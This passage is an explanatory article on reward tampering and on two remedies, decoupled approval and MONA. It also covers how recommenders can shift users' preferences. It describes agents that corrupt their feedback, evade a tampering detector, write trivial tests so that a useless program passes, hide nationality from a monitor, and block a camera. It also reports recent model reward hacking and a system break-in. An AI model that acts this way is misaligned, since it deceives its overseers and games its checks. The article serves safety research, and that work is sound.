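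In the second game, the other player bets on a number that only the agent can see, and the agent scores only by influencing the bet. Protecting the other player's decision removes the agent's reason to lie, but also its reason to tell the truth. Every policy then scores the same, so the agent learns nothing.

Sahbane and colleagues had more success with a shield, a program that checks each new policy for deception during training and rejects any policy that fails. The agent learned to report the number honestly. But the shield needs a safe policy to start from, and theirs checked every possible situation in the game, which may be impossible in anything much larger.

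## Asking for feedback on an action other than the one taken

Most of the designs described so far need a model of the world so that the agent can score imagined futures. Many reinforcement learning systems have no such model. They try an action, receive a score and become more or less likely to repeat the action, so if the action corrupts the score, they learn from the corrupted score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a small change to this procedure. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one, asks a supervisor for feedback on the other, and learns only from that feedback.

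Suppose a personal assistant regularly asks its user for a rating, writes the rating to a file and learns from the file. It could get perfect ratings by rewriting the file. To prevent this, the assistant could describe each action to the user and wait for a rating before acting. The rating for rewriting the file would then arrive while the file was still intact, but the user would have to answer before every action. Decoupled approval lets the user answer later. The assistant may still rewrite the file, but the false rating then counts towards whatever action it happened to ask about, which is usually a different one if it has many to choose from.

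### Approval in place of reward

An ordinary reward scores what has just happened, whereas approval feedback is a supervisor's judgement of an action, including its long-term consequences. A chess player who gives up a queen gains nothing at that moment, but a supervisor who sees that the move wins the game can approve of it. The size of the scores does not matter as long as better actions score higher than worse ones.

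An agent that receives such judgements doesn't need to look ahead itself. It can use myopic optimisation, choosing each action only for its immediate score. This leaves one tampering path open, A_1 → θ_2 → R_2, in which an action corrupts its own score.

Decoupling addresses this path by separating the action the agent asks about, called the query K_1, from the action it performs, A_1. The query can affect the score only through the supervisor's opinion, along K_1 → R_2. The performed action can still disturb the scoring mechanism, but the learning rule gives A_1 no credit for the result.

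Uesato and colleagues study this in a corrupt-feedback decision process, which adds queries and corruption to an ordinary Markov decision process. In state s, the agent sends a query k, and the supervisor's true approval is δ(s, k). The agent receives

c(s′, k, δ(s, k)),

where s′ is the state after the performed action and c is the corruption function.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in 2017 that no learner can cope with every possible corruption function. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, explains why with a game in which pressing one of two buttons earns a point and a scorekeeper reports the results. One day the reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started lying, and the reports from then on would be the same in both cases.

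Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption adds the same amount to every answer, so the agent receives δ(s, k) + c(s′). The amount can depend on what the agent did, but not on what it asked. A button that adds 10 points to whatever score comes next fits this assumption.

### Why the corruption cancels

One version of the method uses policy gradients, a family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly. The policy has adjustable parameters, written w here, which determine the probability π(k | s) of choosing k in state s. Each round has five steps:

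1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a and a query k, independently, from the same policy.
3. It performs a, which leads to the state s′.
4. It receives a score for the query, d = δ(s, k) + c(s′).
5. It adds α × d × ∇ log π(k | s) to its parameters w.

The expression ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which changing w makes k more likely, and α is a small step size. A positive score therefore makes the query more likely in future, and a negative score makes it less likely. If the agent always asked about the action it performed, this would be the ordinary policy-gradient algorithm.

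Leaving out α, the average update is

E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The first term is what the agent would learn from uncorrupted approval. The second splits into two separate averages because the corruption depends on a, which the agent drew independently of k. The last factor is always zero. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely by the same total:

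Σ_k π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = ∇ Σ_k π(k | s) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The corruption term therefore vanishes on average, however large the corruption is.

For example, suppose an agent can work, which has a true approval of 1, or press a button, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next score. It currently chooses each half the time. The agent has a single parameter, and increasing it makes working more likely. An answer about working changes the parameter by +0.5 times the score, and an answer about pressing by −0.5 times the score.

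| Action performed | Query | Score received | Movement towards working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | +0.5 |
| Work | Press | 0 | 0 |
| Press | Work | 11 | +5.5 |
| Press | Press | 10 | −5 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average movement is (0.5 + 0 + 5.5 − 5)/4 = 0.25, the same as if the button did nothing. An agent that always asks about the action it performs encounters only the top and bottom rows. Its average movement is (0.5 − 5)/2 = −2.25, so it learns to press the button.

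The cancellation doesn't depend on the equal odds. If the agent pressed the button 90% of the time, the average movement would be 0.09 with or without corruption. But individual updates can be much larger than the average and go in the wrong direction, so heavy corruption makes learning noisier.

The proof concerns the average direction of each update. It doesn't guarantee that an agent with a neural network will reach the best policy, since ordinary policy gradients don't guarantee that either.

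### Why Q-learning needs a correction

In decoupled Q-learning, an answer changes only Q(s, k), the agent's estimate of the score for the query:

Q(s, k) ← (1 − α) Q(s, k) + α d.

At any given moment, the agent draws its action and its query independently, but both draws depend on the current estimates, which change during training. The agent mostly takes, and mostly asks about, whichever action has the higher estimate. Most answers about pressing therefore come when the agent presses the button, so they include the extra 10 points, while most answers about working come when it works, so they don't include them.

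Suppose the agent chooses the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time, and each action has the higher estimate for half of training. The average scores are then as follows.

| Query | While pressing leads | While working leads | Over all answers | With both periods weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Press | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 5 |

In each period, working scores 1 more than pressing. But 90% of the answers about pressing come from the period when scores are high, and this confounding makes pressing look far better overall.

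The correction divides the size of each update by the probability of asking that question, so an answer to a rare question changes its estimate more. Both periods then count equally. Uesato and colleagues prove that with this correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the differences in true approval. The estimates may be too high, but they rank the actions correctly. The proof covers agents that store a separate estimate for every state and action.

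The researchers ran each method 100 times on a two-action problem with these same numbers, starting from random estimates. The corrected version favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. The uncorrected version did so in only 15 runs, and ordinary Q-learning from approval did so in none. In one run of the uncorrected version, the estimate for the right action rose slowly until it overtook the estimate for the other action. The agent then stopped corrupting its scores, the extra points disappeared, and the estimate for the right action fell sharply.

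Both versions receive the same feedback, and the query cannot cause corruption in either. A causal diagram of the objective would therefore not show that one of them learns to tamper. Uesato and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to analyse the learning algorithm.

### Apples and movable blocks

To test the method on agents with neural networks, Uesato and colleagues used *REALab*, a simulated 3D environment in which feedback reaches the agent through objects it can move. Two blocks form a register, and the distance between them represents the latest score. Moving one block corrupts the next score, and moving the other also corrupts all later scores.

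In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10, but taking the large apple ends the episode. The best plan is to collect the small apples first.

A simulated supervisor provided the approval. The researchers trained an agent with secure access to the true rewards, then used its estimates to judge how much better or worse each action was than the average action. This supervisor knew the task well but did not try to penalise tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the score the agent received ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

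| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval only, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval only, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure access to true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

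The figures are averages of two training runs. Tampering differed by less than 3% between them, but it varied by 20% across three runs of the standard agents.

The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples. It penalised the agent for suspected tampering and ended the episode when its estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. When tested on a standard agent that was not in its training data, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector learned to evade it by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. This agent tampered without ending the episode in 46% of episodes. The detector was more useful for an agent with secure rewards, which had no reason to evade it. That agent's tampering fell from 6% to 2%. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest combining detectors with methods such as decoupling.

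### What myopia and decoupling each contributed

The standard agent used a form of Q-learning, so the fairest comparison is with the other Q-learning agents. Switching to myopic optimisation of approval reduced tampering from 78% to 26%, and decoupling reduced it further to 12%, so most of the improvement came before decoupling. That earlier improvement can't all be credited to myopia, because the switch also gave the agent a supervisor who already knew how to do the task. The researchers did not test a myopic agent with ordinary rewards or a far-sighted agent with approval.

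With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as the agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from tampering. The return rose by only 0.3, which is within the variation between training runs.

The approval-only agents tampered only when they came across a register on their way to the apples. In one example, the agent picked up the register, threw it to get a high score, and then went back to collecting apples. Myopia removed the agents' motive to go looking for registers, but they still had a motive to use one within reach. The benefit of adding decoupling therefore depends on how often an agent comes across chances to tamper while doing its task. Decoupling may matter more for agents that choose high-level actions, such as giving instructions to another program, because one such action could start a long series of steps that includes tampering.

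In a second task, where the agent had to collect some objects and avoid others, decoupling did not make the approval-based agents tamper less. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, while all the approval-based agents, decoupled or not, did so in 1% to 3%. The researchers had trained the supervisor for this task to disapprove of tampering, which may have been enough by itself to keep their rates low.

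Another experiment used 1,000 small, randomly generated tasks, each with 10 states and 4 actions. Decoupled policy gradients earned at least 80% of the supervisor's own return in every task, while the approval-only version did so in 35% of them.

### Corruption that depends on the question

The proofs no longer apply if tampering raises the scores of some queries more than others. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if it increases the score specifically for queries about that action. They think their assumption that tampering corrupts the scores of all queries equally is too strong for many real settings.

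Suppose the button adds 10 only to answers about pressing. If the agent presses it with probability p, queries about pressing score 10p on average, and queries about working score 1. The agent learns to work if p is below 10% and to press if p is higher. An agent that always asks about the action it performs would learn to press no matter how rarely it pressed at first, because each press would score 10.

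Decoupling can therefore still help when self-aggrandising actions are rare. Uesato and colleagues suspect this could support a more general guarantee and may partly explain their results in *REALab*, where the assumption doesn't strictly hold. They leave the proof to future work.

The distinction also matters when the supervisor is a person whom the agent can influence. If an assistant made its user equally more generous towards every action, the change would cancel out. But if it led the user to prefer things that are easy to provide, the change would not cancel out, because it would raise the scores of some actions relative to others. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a language model trained on human feedback can exploit the training process to reinforce a particular behaviour, such as promoting a brand.

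### Judging actions that nobody took

The theory assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate. Decoupling makes this harder to achieve, because the supervisor has to judge actions the agent didn't perform and can't see how they would have turned out. Judging individual motor commands would be especially difficult, so designers might have a robot propose goals instead, such as places to go. But larger actions like these give the agent more room to tamper within a single step.

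Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, argues that the supervisor needs to know fairly little about tampering. If the personal assistant asks about rewriting the ratings file, the user only has to see that this wouldn't help with the assistant's job, not that it would corrupt the feedback. But if the user approved the rewrite, the assistant would learn to do it.

The supervisor also has to consider what the agent will do next. A narrow bridge may be the best route for a robot with good balance but a bad one for a robot that will fall off halfway. In the experiments, the supervisor scored each action as if a well-trained agent would carry on from there. Uesato and colleagues say that approval should ideally reflect the current agent's abilities, but this would require people to keep adjusting their judgements as the agent learned.

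How the agent responds to correction also depends on the supervisor. A TI-ignoring agent leaves a broken receiver alone, but a decoupled approval agent will learn to repair one if the supervisor approves of repairs. The approval agent has no reason to resist a later change in the supervisor's standards, because later scores don't affect its present choice.

### Tampering by accident

The decoupled agents still tampered in 6% and 12% of episodes. If the supervisor ignores tampering, the feedback doesn't teach the agent to avoid the registers, so it may knock one over on its way to an apple. In the second task, supervisors that ignored tampering often tampered themselves, and so did agents trained on their approval. Decoupling protects the feedback only if such side effects do little harm, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability.

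Shah notes that the experiments reset the environment after each episode, which undid any damage. Outside a simulation, tampering may be permanent. The agent could keep learning if an accident permanently added 10 to every score, because the differences between actions would stay the same, but it would learn nothing more if the accident replaced every score with the same number.

An agent that learns by trial and error may also have to tamper before it finds out tampering isn't worthwhile. This may be acceptable if each instance does little damage, but not if one action can rewrite the reward function's source code. Shah thinks removing the incentive might prevent tampering altogether in a more advanced agent that reasons about its actions before trying them.

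### The cost of approval

The approval-based agents in the main experiments trained for about 100 million steps, although many stopped improving much earlier. A person answering one query per second would need more than three years without a break to answer 100 million queries. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based systems that learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those systems did not use decoupling.

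Designers could train a model to imitate the supervisor. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this with a myopic agent in a small grid where blocking a camera lets the agent score twice. With learned approval, the best agent never blocked the camera but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for an agent with perfect approval. Heath attributes the lower rate to too little training (1,536 steps).

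Another way to save the supervisor's time is to let a frozen model finish the task after each action and use the result as approval. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a language model that summarised loan applications and was not supposed to reveal the applicant's nationality. The summarising model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the frozen model used these hints in its decisions. The paper describes the scheme as conceptually related to decoupled approval, but the scheme scored the action the model took. Heath's agents didn't ask about a separate action either, so the 2020 experiments still appear to be the main direct test of decoupling.

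## Rewarding each step by foresight instead of by outcomes

In the *REALab* experiments, most of the drop in tampering came when the agents switched to short-sighted learning from a supervisor's approval, before the researchers added decoupling. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, uses short-sighted learning without decoupling's separate query. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in 2025 for agents whose plans may become too complicated for people to check. The agent learns from one step at a time. An overseer, the person or program that supplies the reward, adds a forecast of how useful each step will be later.

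### Hacks that take more than one step

MONA is a remedy for reward hacking, which is getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. The term covers both tampering with the reward and exploiting loopholes in a badly written one. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the answer highly. In a multi-step hack, the high reward requires at least two steps. For example, a thief who wants to take money without being caught must first cover the security camera, which gains nothing by itself.

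Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks much harder to detect than single-step ones. There are more possible sequences of actions than single actions, early steps can undermine the checks on later ones, and a long plan can lead to situations that nobody has seen before. Developers usually deal with a hack by changing the reward after they notice the bad behaviour, but MONA is meant to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks even when nobody can recognise them.

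### What the agent adds up

At step k, an ordinary agent chooses the action a_k that maximises the expected value of

r(s_k, a_k) + r(s_(k+1), a_(k+1)) + … + r(s_m, a_m).

A MONA agent maximises only

r_I(s_k, a_k) + r_A(s_k, a_k),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the action eventually leads to.

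A model rewarded for each step can still gain by taking a worse step now that makes later steps score better, if it is trained to maximise the sum of those rewards. In Filan's (2025) interview, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, a member of the team, said that developers who reward a language model's intermediate steps currently typically train it this way. He considers the usual training of chatbots on human ratings closer to MONA, because it typically optimises one response at a time.

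In the causal diagram for the first action, A_1, the rewards from R_3 onwards are no longer utilities, and a new utility, F_2, represents the overseer's approval of that action. Farquhar and colleagues prove which variables the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on when it chooses A_1.

| Variable | Ordinary agent | MONA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Next state, S_2 | Yes | Yes |
| Next reward, R_2 | Yes | Yes |
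| Approval, F_2 | Not in the diagram | Yes |
| Later states, from S_3 | Yes | No |
| Later rewards, from R_3 | Yes | No |

The proof applies the path criterion. For an ordinary agent, the path A_1 → S_2 → S_3 → R_3 ends in a utility, and similar paths reach every later reward. For a MONA agent, no path leads from S_3 to a utility.

Like other short-sighted agents, a MONA agent gains nothing from the slow tampering routes or from blocking a later correction. It can still gain through the path A_1 → θ_2 → R_2 and through any route by which its action can influence the overseer's opinion.

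An agent that optimises short-sightedly can still be competent. Suppose the approval equals the reward that some expert would collect after the agent's action. The agent then picks the best action at every step on the assumption that the expert will take over, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that it does at least as well as the expert. An agent that only imitated the expert could not outperform them. If the expert's policy were optimal for the environment's reward, the MONA agent would be optimal too. But if that reward were faulty, approval that forecast it perfectly would lead the agent to the same hacks as ordinary reinforcement learning.

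### Writing the tests its own code must pass

Farquhar and colleagues first tested MONA on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that solved programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output, and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The rating of the tests counted for a tenth as much as the program's reward.

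The ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards. The agents differed only in whether the reward for the program influenced how they learned to write tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, then wrote the same test ten times using a list that was already in order. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent scored higher than the MONA agent on tests the agents wrote themselves, but lower on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

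Suppose thorough tests get a rating of 1 and the program passes 60% of them, while trivial tests get a rating of 0.8 and the program passes them all. If we ignore the length penalty, the ordinary agent gets 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for thorough tests and 0.08 + 1 = 1.08 for trivial ones, so it writes trivial tests. The MONA agent compares only the weighted ratings, 0.1 and 0.08, when it writes its tests, so it writes thorough ones.

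Filan asked why trivial tests did not get full marks, since they were correct. Lindner thought the rating model probably also somewhat preferred more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team did not try rewarding correctness alone. If trivial and comprehensive tests had been rated equally, the MONA agent would have had no incentive to choose one over the other, and its tests would have depended on habits from earlier training. The overseer therefore probably needed to rate honest work slightly higher, but it didn't need to recognise the hack.

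The setting was also artificial. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because otherwise it solved such problems too well for training to improve it. Lindner describes the experiments as models of particular failures, not as realistic attempts to build a better coding agent.

### Information that a monitor misses

In another two-step task, the same language model reviewed invented loan applications. It wrote a summary of each one, then accepted or rejected the application based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary.

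The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per decision.

The ordinary agent did better than this, although the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the agent's reward fell sharply, so its decisions must have depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made almost no difference. The researchers ran each method five times.

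Something other than the penalty may have led the ordinary agent to hide what it was doing. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed the information covertly. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

They also checked whether the hack depended on both steps. Early in training, an untrained copy of the model could make decisions from the ordinary agent's summaries almost as well as the agent could. Later the agent did much better than the copy, which suggests that its summaries and decisions had adapted to each other.

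MONA removes an agent's incentive to plant traces of nationality in a summary for later use. Filan pointed out that the agent still has a reason to use any trace that gets in by accident, since this improves its reward for the decision. Lindner agreed that more intensive training might lead the agent to do this.

### A box in front of the camera

To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors it and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Pushing a box into the camera's line of sight is a form of input tampering, and it lets the agent then push both boxes into the hole. The second box adds as much reward as 100 moves subtract, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves,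 so blocking the camera always increases the agent's total reward if it has time to push in both boxes.

The researchers obtained the approval by training a separate policy on a corrected reward, which subtracted 1 for a second box. They approved of each action according to how well this policy would do from the resulting position. The policy would push in only one box whether or not the camera was blocked, so blocking it earned no extra approval.

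They also tried settings between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent adds up its rewards over several steps and then adds the overseer's approval. The number of steps is called the optimisation horizon. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first in the positions where the hack took the fewest moves.

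Next they added random errors to the approval. A very short-sighted agent with poor approval often failed at the task, but looking further ahead made up for this. The errors increased the number of steps the agent had to look ahead to do the task well, but barely changed the number it needed to discover the hack. Even with large errors, the agent did the task well without hacking over a range of horizons, and Lindner gave five to fifteen steps as a rough example.

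In a version with partly transparent boxes, the agent sometimes needed two or three of them to block the camera, so the researchers could use a longer horizon without causing hacking. Outside an experiment, designers would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

Lindner said random errors are fairly harmless because they are unlikely to favour every step of a hack. A systematic error might favour every one, but the experiment did not test this.

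A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward either. Suppose one route gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, in that order, while another gives −1, 10 and −100. With no approval signal, an agent that looks one step ahead takes the first route and ends up with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares two-step totals of −9 and 9, takes the second route and ends up with −91. Because of examples like this, the team could not prove that short-sighted agents never carry out long hacks. An agent might also complete the first part of a hack by accident and then need only a short horizon to finish it.

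A further experiment tested whether MONA's agents avoid the hack because of their incentives or only because they never discover it. The researchers used MONA to train a neural network that already blocked the camera every time. The network unlearned the hack and began to push in one box, after about as much training as an untrained network needed to learn the task.

### A reproduction, and approval learned from examples

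Heath repackaged the camera environment in 2026 and compared the results that the original team had released for neural-network agents.

| Agent | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, with approval from the trained policy | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original team's data, so they confirm what that data contains but do not independently replicate the training. Heath did rerun the simpler version of the experiment, which uses a table to store a value for each position.

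The last row shows the best result from Heath's own agents. Two small classifiers estimated how likely each move was to belong to the intended behaviour and to the hack, and the approval was the difference between these estimates. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. The lack of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can rarely get one box into the hole has little chance of getting two in. The classifiers also needed examples of the hack to learn from, whereas MONA is intended for cases where nobody can identify the hack.

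### How observed outcomes reopen the path

Approval must not depend on the action's actual outcome. In the version of the loan task described earlier, the result of a frozen model's decision served as approval for the summary, so the hints about nationality returned. Changing an applicant's nationality again changed the decisions.

In the diagram, the objective no longer includes the later reward R_3, but the approval now depends on a substitute for it:

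A_1 → S_2 → Â_2 → R̂_3 → F_2.

S_2 contains the summary, Â_2 is the frozen model's decision, and R̂_3 is the reward for that decision. The approval reopens the path that MONA cut. Although the agent can't gain by cooperating with its later self, it can gain by learning what influences the frozen model.

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, listed here from roughly the safest to the least safe.

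| How the overseer judges a step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task personally | The agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on, without watching what happens | The overseer may misjudge the step |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee the reward from a hack without reporting that it is a hack |
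| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and observes the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent may learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases. Judging a plan is easier than inventing one, so an overseer can approve of steps they would not have thought of.

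### A forecast that ends well for the wrong reason

An overseer who rewards each step based on a forecast can still reward a multi-step hack, even without ever observing an outcome. Filan put this objection to Lindner, using an example from Richard Ngo. An AI system is writing a book, and the overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest. The overseer foresees that the book will sell well but not that it will be propaganda for AI, and so approves a paragraph that begins the hack.

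Lindner accepted that such a strategy could earn the most approval but thought training was unlikely to find it. Each preparatory step would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest one, and preparations for a hack usually look odd. In the camera task, for instance, pushing a box away from the hole does not look like progress.

Filan and Lindner agreed that an overseer is dangerous when they foresee that a step will lead to a high reward but don't foresee the hack behind it, because the agent then benefits. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve of the step, and one who foresees both will disapprove. Filan suggested that an overseer might foresee only the reward if the agent handed part of the task to a company or another program. The overseer might correctly predict that the company would meet its target without being able to predict how. Lindner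 said the team had no general method for designing approval that avoids this.

### Hacks within a step, and habits from earlier training

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The penalty for long code helped discourage this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to detect and correct than hacks spread over many steps, but this is a practical judgement that they do not prove.

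It also depends on how much the agent can do in one step. Lindner recommends the longest step within which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up something irreversible. For a highly capable agent, that step might have to be very short.

The agent also has an incentive to make each action look better to the overseer than it is. Designers could ask the agent to explain every action before the overseer judges it, which might help the overseer understand an unfamiliar plan. But Farquhar and colleagues note that explanations could also make single-step hacking more likely, because they give the agent another way to persuade the overseer.

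The theorem also does not rule out hacks that come from the model's own dispositions. A language model learns from text, and sometimes from other training, before MONA begins. If it has acquired goals of its own, it may pursue them over many steps even though its current training gives it no reason to.

### When the price is worth paying

A MONA agent will miss good strategies whose value no overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it in advance.

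Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this example overstated how much performance is lost by rewarding foresight. Commentators found the move strange but soon saw some sense in it, and Lee Sedol took it seriously. Other innovations by Go programs make sense to people only after they look about ten moves ahead. Filan proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to find out how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner expected that such a program could become significantly better than any human player if the approval were good enough, though it would still miss some exceptional moves.

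Producing the approval also takes work. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that accurate rewards for individual steps require expert knowledge and careful annotation, and that every reward a designer adds gives the model something new to exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues think MONA's drawbacks are acceptable when designers can trust neither their measure of the final outcome nor their ability to judge the agent's steps. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which they considered too weak and too limited in their uses to need it. They recommended better monitoring first, except where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable.

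They also warned against using a monitor's verdicts to train an ordinary agent. Suppose an agent meant to make money starts sending malicious software, and a scanner catches it. If the designers penalise the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to disguise the software. Later rewards would give a MONA agent no reason to learn this, though it might still do so if the disguise earned it more immediate reward or approval.

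AI agents' behaviour has changed since that advice. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that exploits have become more frequent and involve more steps. In one set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of attempts. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. These cases weaken the argument that monitoring and repairs will be enough for current systems. They do not show that MONA would have prevented the behaviour, because an agent that can break into a computer system within a single step could still have an incentive to do so under MONA.

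## When the reward function is a person whose preferences change

The designs described so far assume that there is an intended reward function, and that any change moves the agent closer to it or further from it. When an agent serves a person directly, θ can be that person's preferences, which change over time, sometimes for good reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, opens with Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant may have caused the change by soothing her worries about her health, in which case it is unclear whether it should serve the earlier Alice or the later one.

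### Freezing a model of the user

Everitt and colleagues redesigned a recommender so that its reward is the clicks predicted from a frozen model of the user's earlier opinions. It therefore serves the user as they were before its posts influenced them. In the causal diagram, the redesign removes the arrow from the user's influenced opinions to the utility but keeps the arrow from the posts to those opinions. The system can still shift the user's opinions, though it has no incentive to do so.

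The frozen model also goes out of date. Suppose a user clicks on 60% of political posts and 50% of gardening posts, so the recommender shows politics. If the user later tires of politics and would click on only 20% of those posts, the model still predicts 60%, so the recommender keeps showing them. Retraining would correct the prediction, but the new model would describe opinions the recommender had helped form.

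This problem extends beyond recommenders. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that alignment methods target either fixed values or a user's present preferences, and so don't allow for later changes in the user or in society. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) cites simulations in which people's preferences change but the reward model doesn't, which leads to reward hacking or goal drift.

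### A decision process with changing rewards

Carroll and colleagues extend the ordinary Markov decision process to a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has a set of world states, a set of actions, a set Θ of reward parameters, and a reward function R_θ for each θ in Θ. Its transition rule covers the world and the person together:

T(s_(t+1), θ_(t+1) | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

Here θ_t is the person's cognitive state, which is everything about them that affects how they judge the agent at time t, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. Any θ can score any step, even one at which the person had a different θ. This lets the model represent people's current views about how others should treat them later.

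In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer, and doing nothing makes him a sceptic again. He gives the system's actions these scores:

| Bob's state | Score for showing conspiracies | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | −100 | 10 |
| Believer | 100 | −100 |

As a sceptic, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracies, even if he were to become a believer, but as a believer he wants it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have, as is the case here. Somebody therefore has to decide which preferences count before the system can optimise anything.

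### Eight objectives applied to Bob

The paper compares eight objectives. If Bob starts as a sceptic and the system acts five times, the best plan under each objective is one of the two scored in the table.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Always show conspiracies | Never show them | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those Bob has at that step | 300 | 50 | Always |
| Myopic | Those he has now, counting only the present step | −100 | 10 | Never |
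| Constrained real-time | Those he has at that step, provided they develop as they would if the system did nothing | Not allowed | 50 | Never |
| Final | Those he has at the end | 500 | 50 | Always |
| Initial | Those he had at the start | −500 | 50 | Never |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had at that step if the system had done nothing | −500 | 50 | Never |
| Privileged | One set that the designers choose | −500 or 500 | 50 or −500 | Depends on the set |
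| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Not allowed | 50 or −500 | Never |

The real-time objective scores each step by the person's preferences at that moment, so it rewards any influence that makes the person easier to please, provided the benefit arrives within the planning horizon. Showing Bob the first conspiracy theory yields a reward of −100, and each later one yields 100. Over two steps, showing them totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, so the system turns Bob into a believer. For deterministic settings with two reward functions and no way back to the original one, Carroll and colleagues prove that influence is optimal over a long enough horizon if the long-run average reward after it is higher than the best available without it. They consider this objective the closest match to recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on users'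 clicks.

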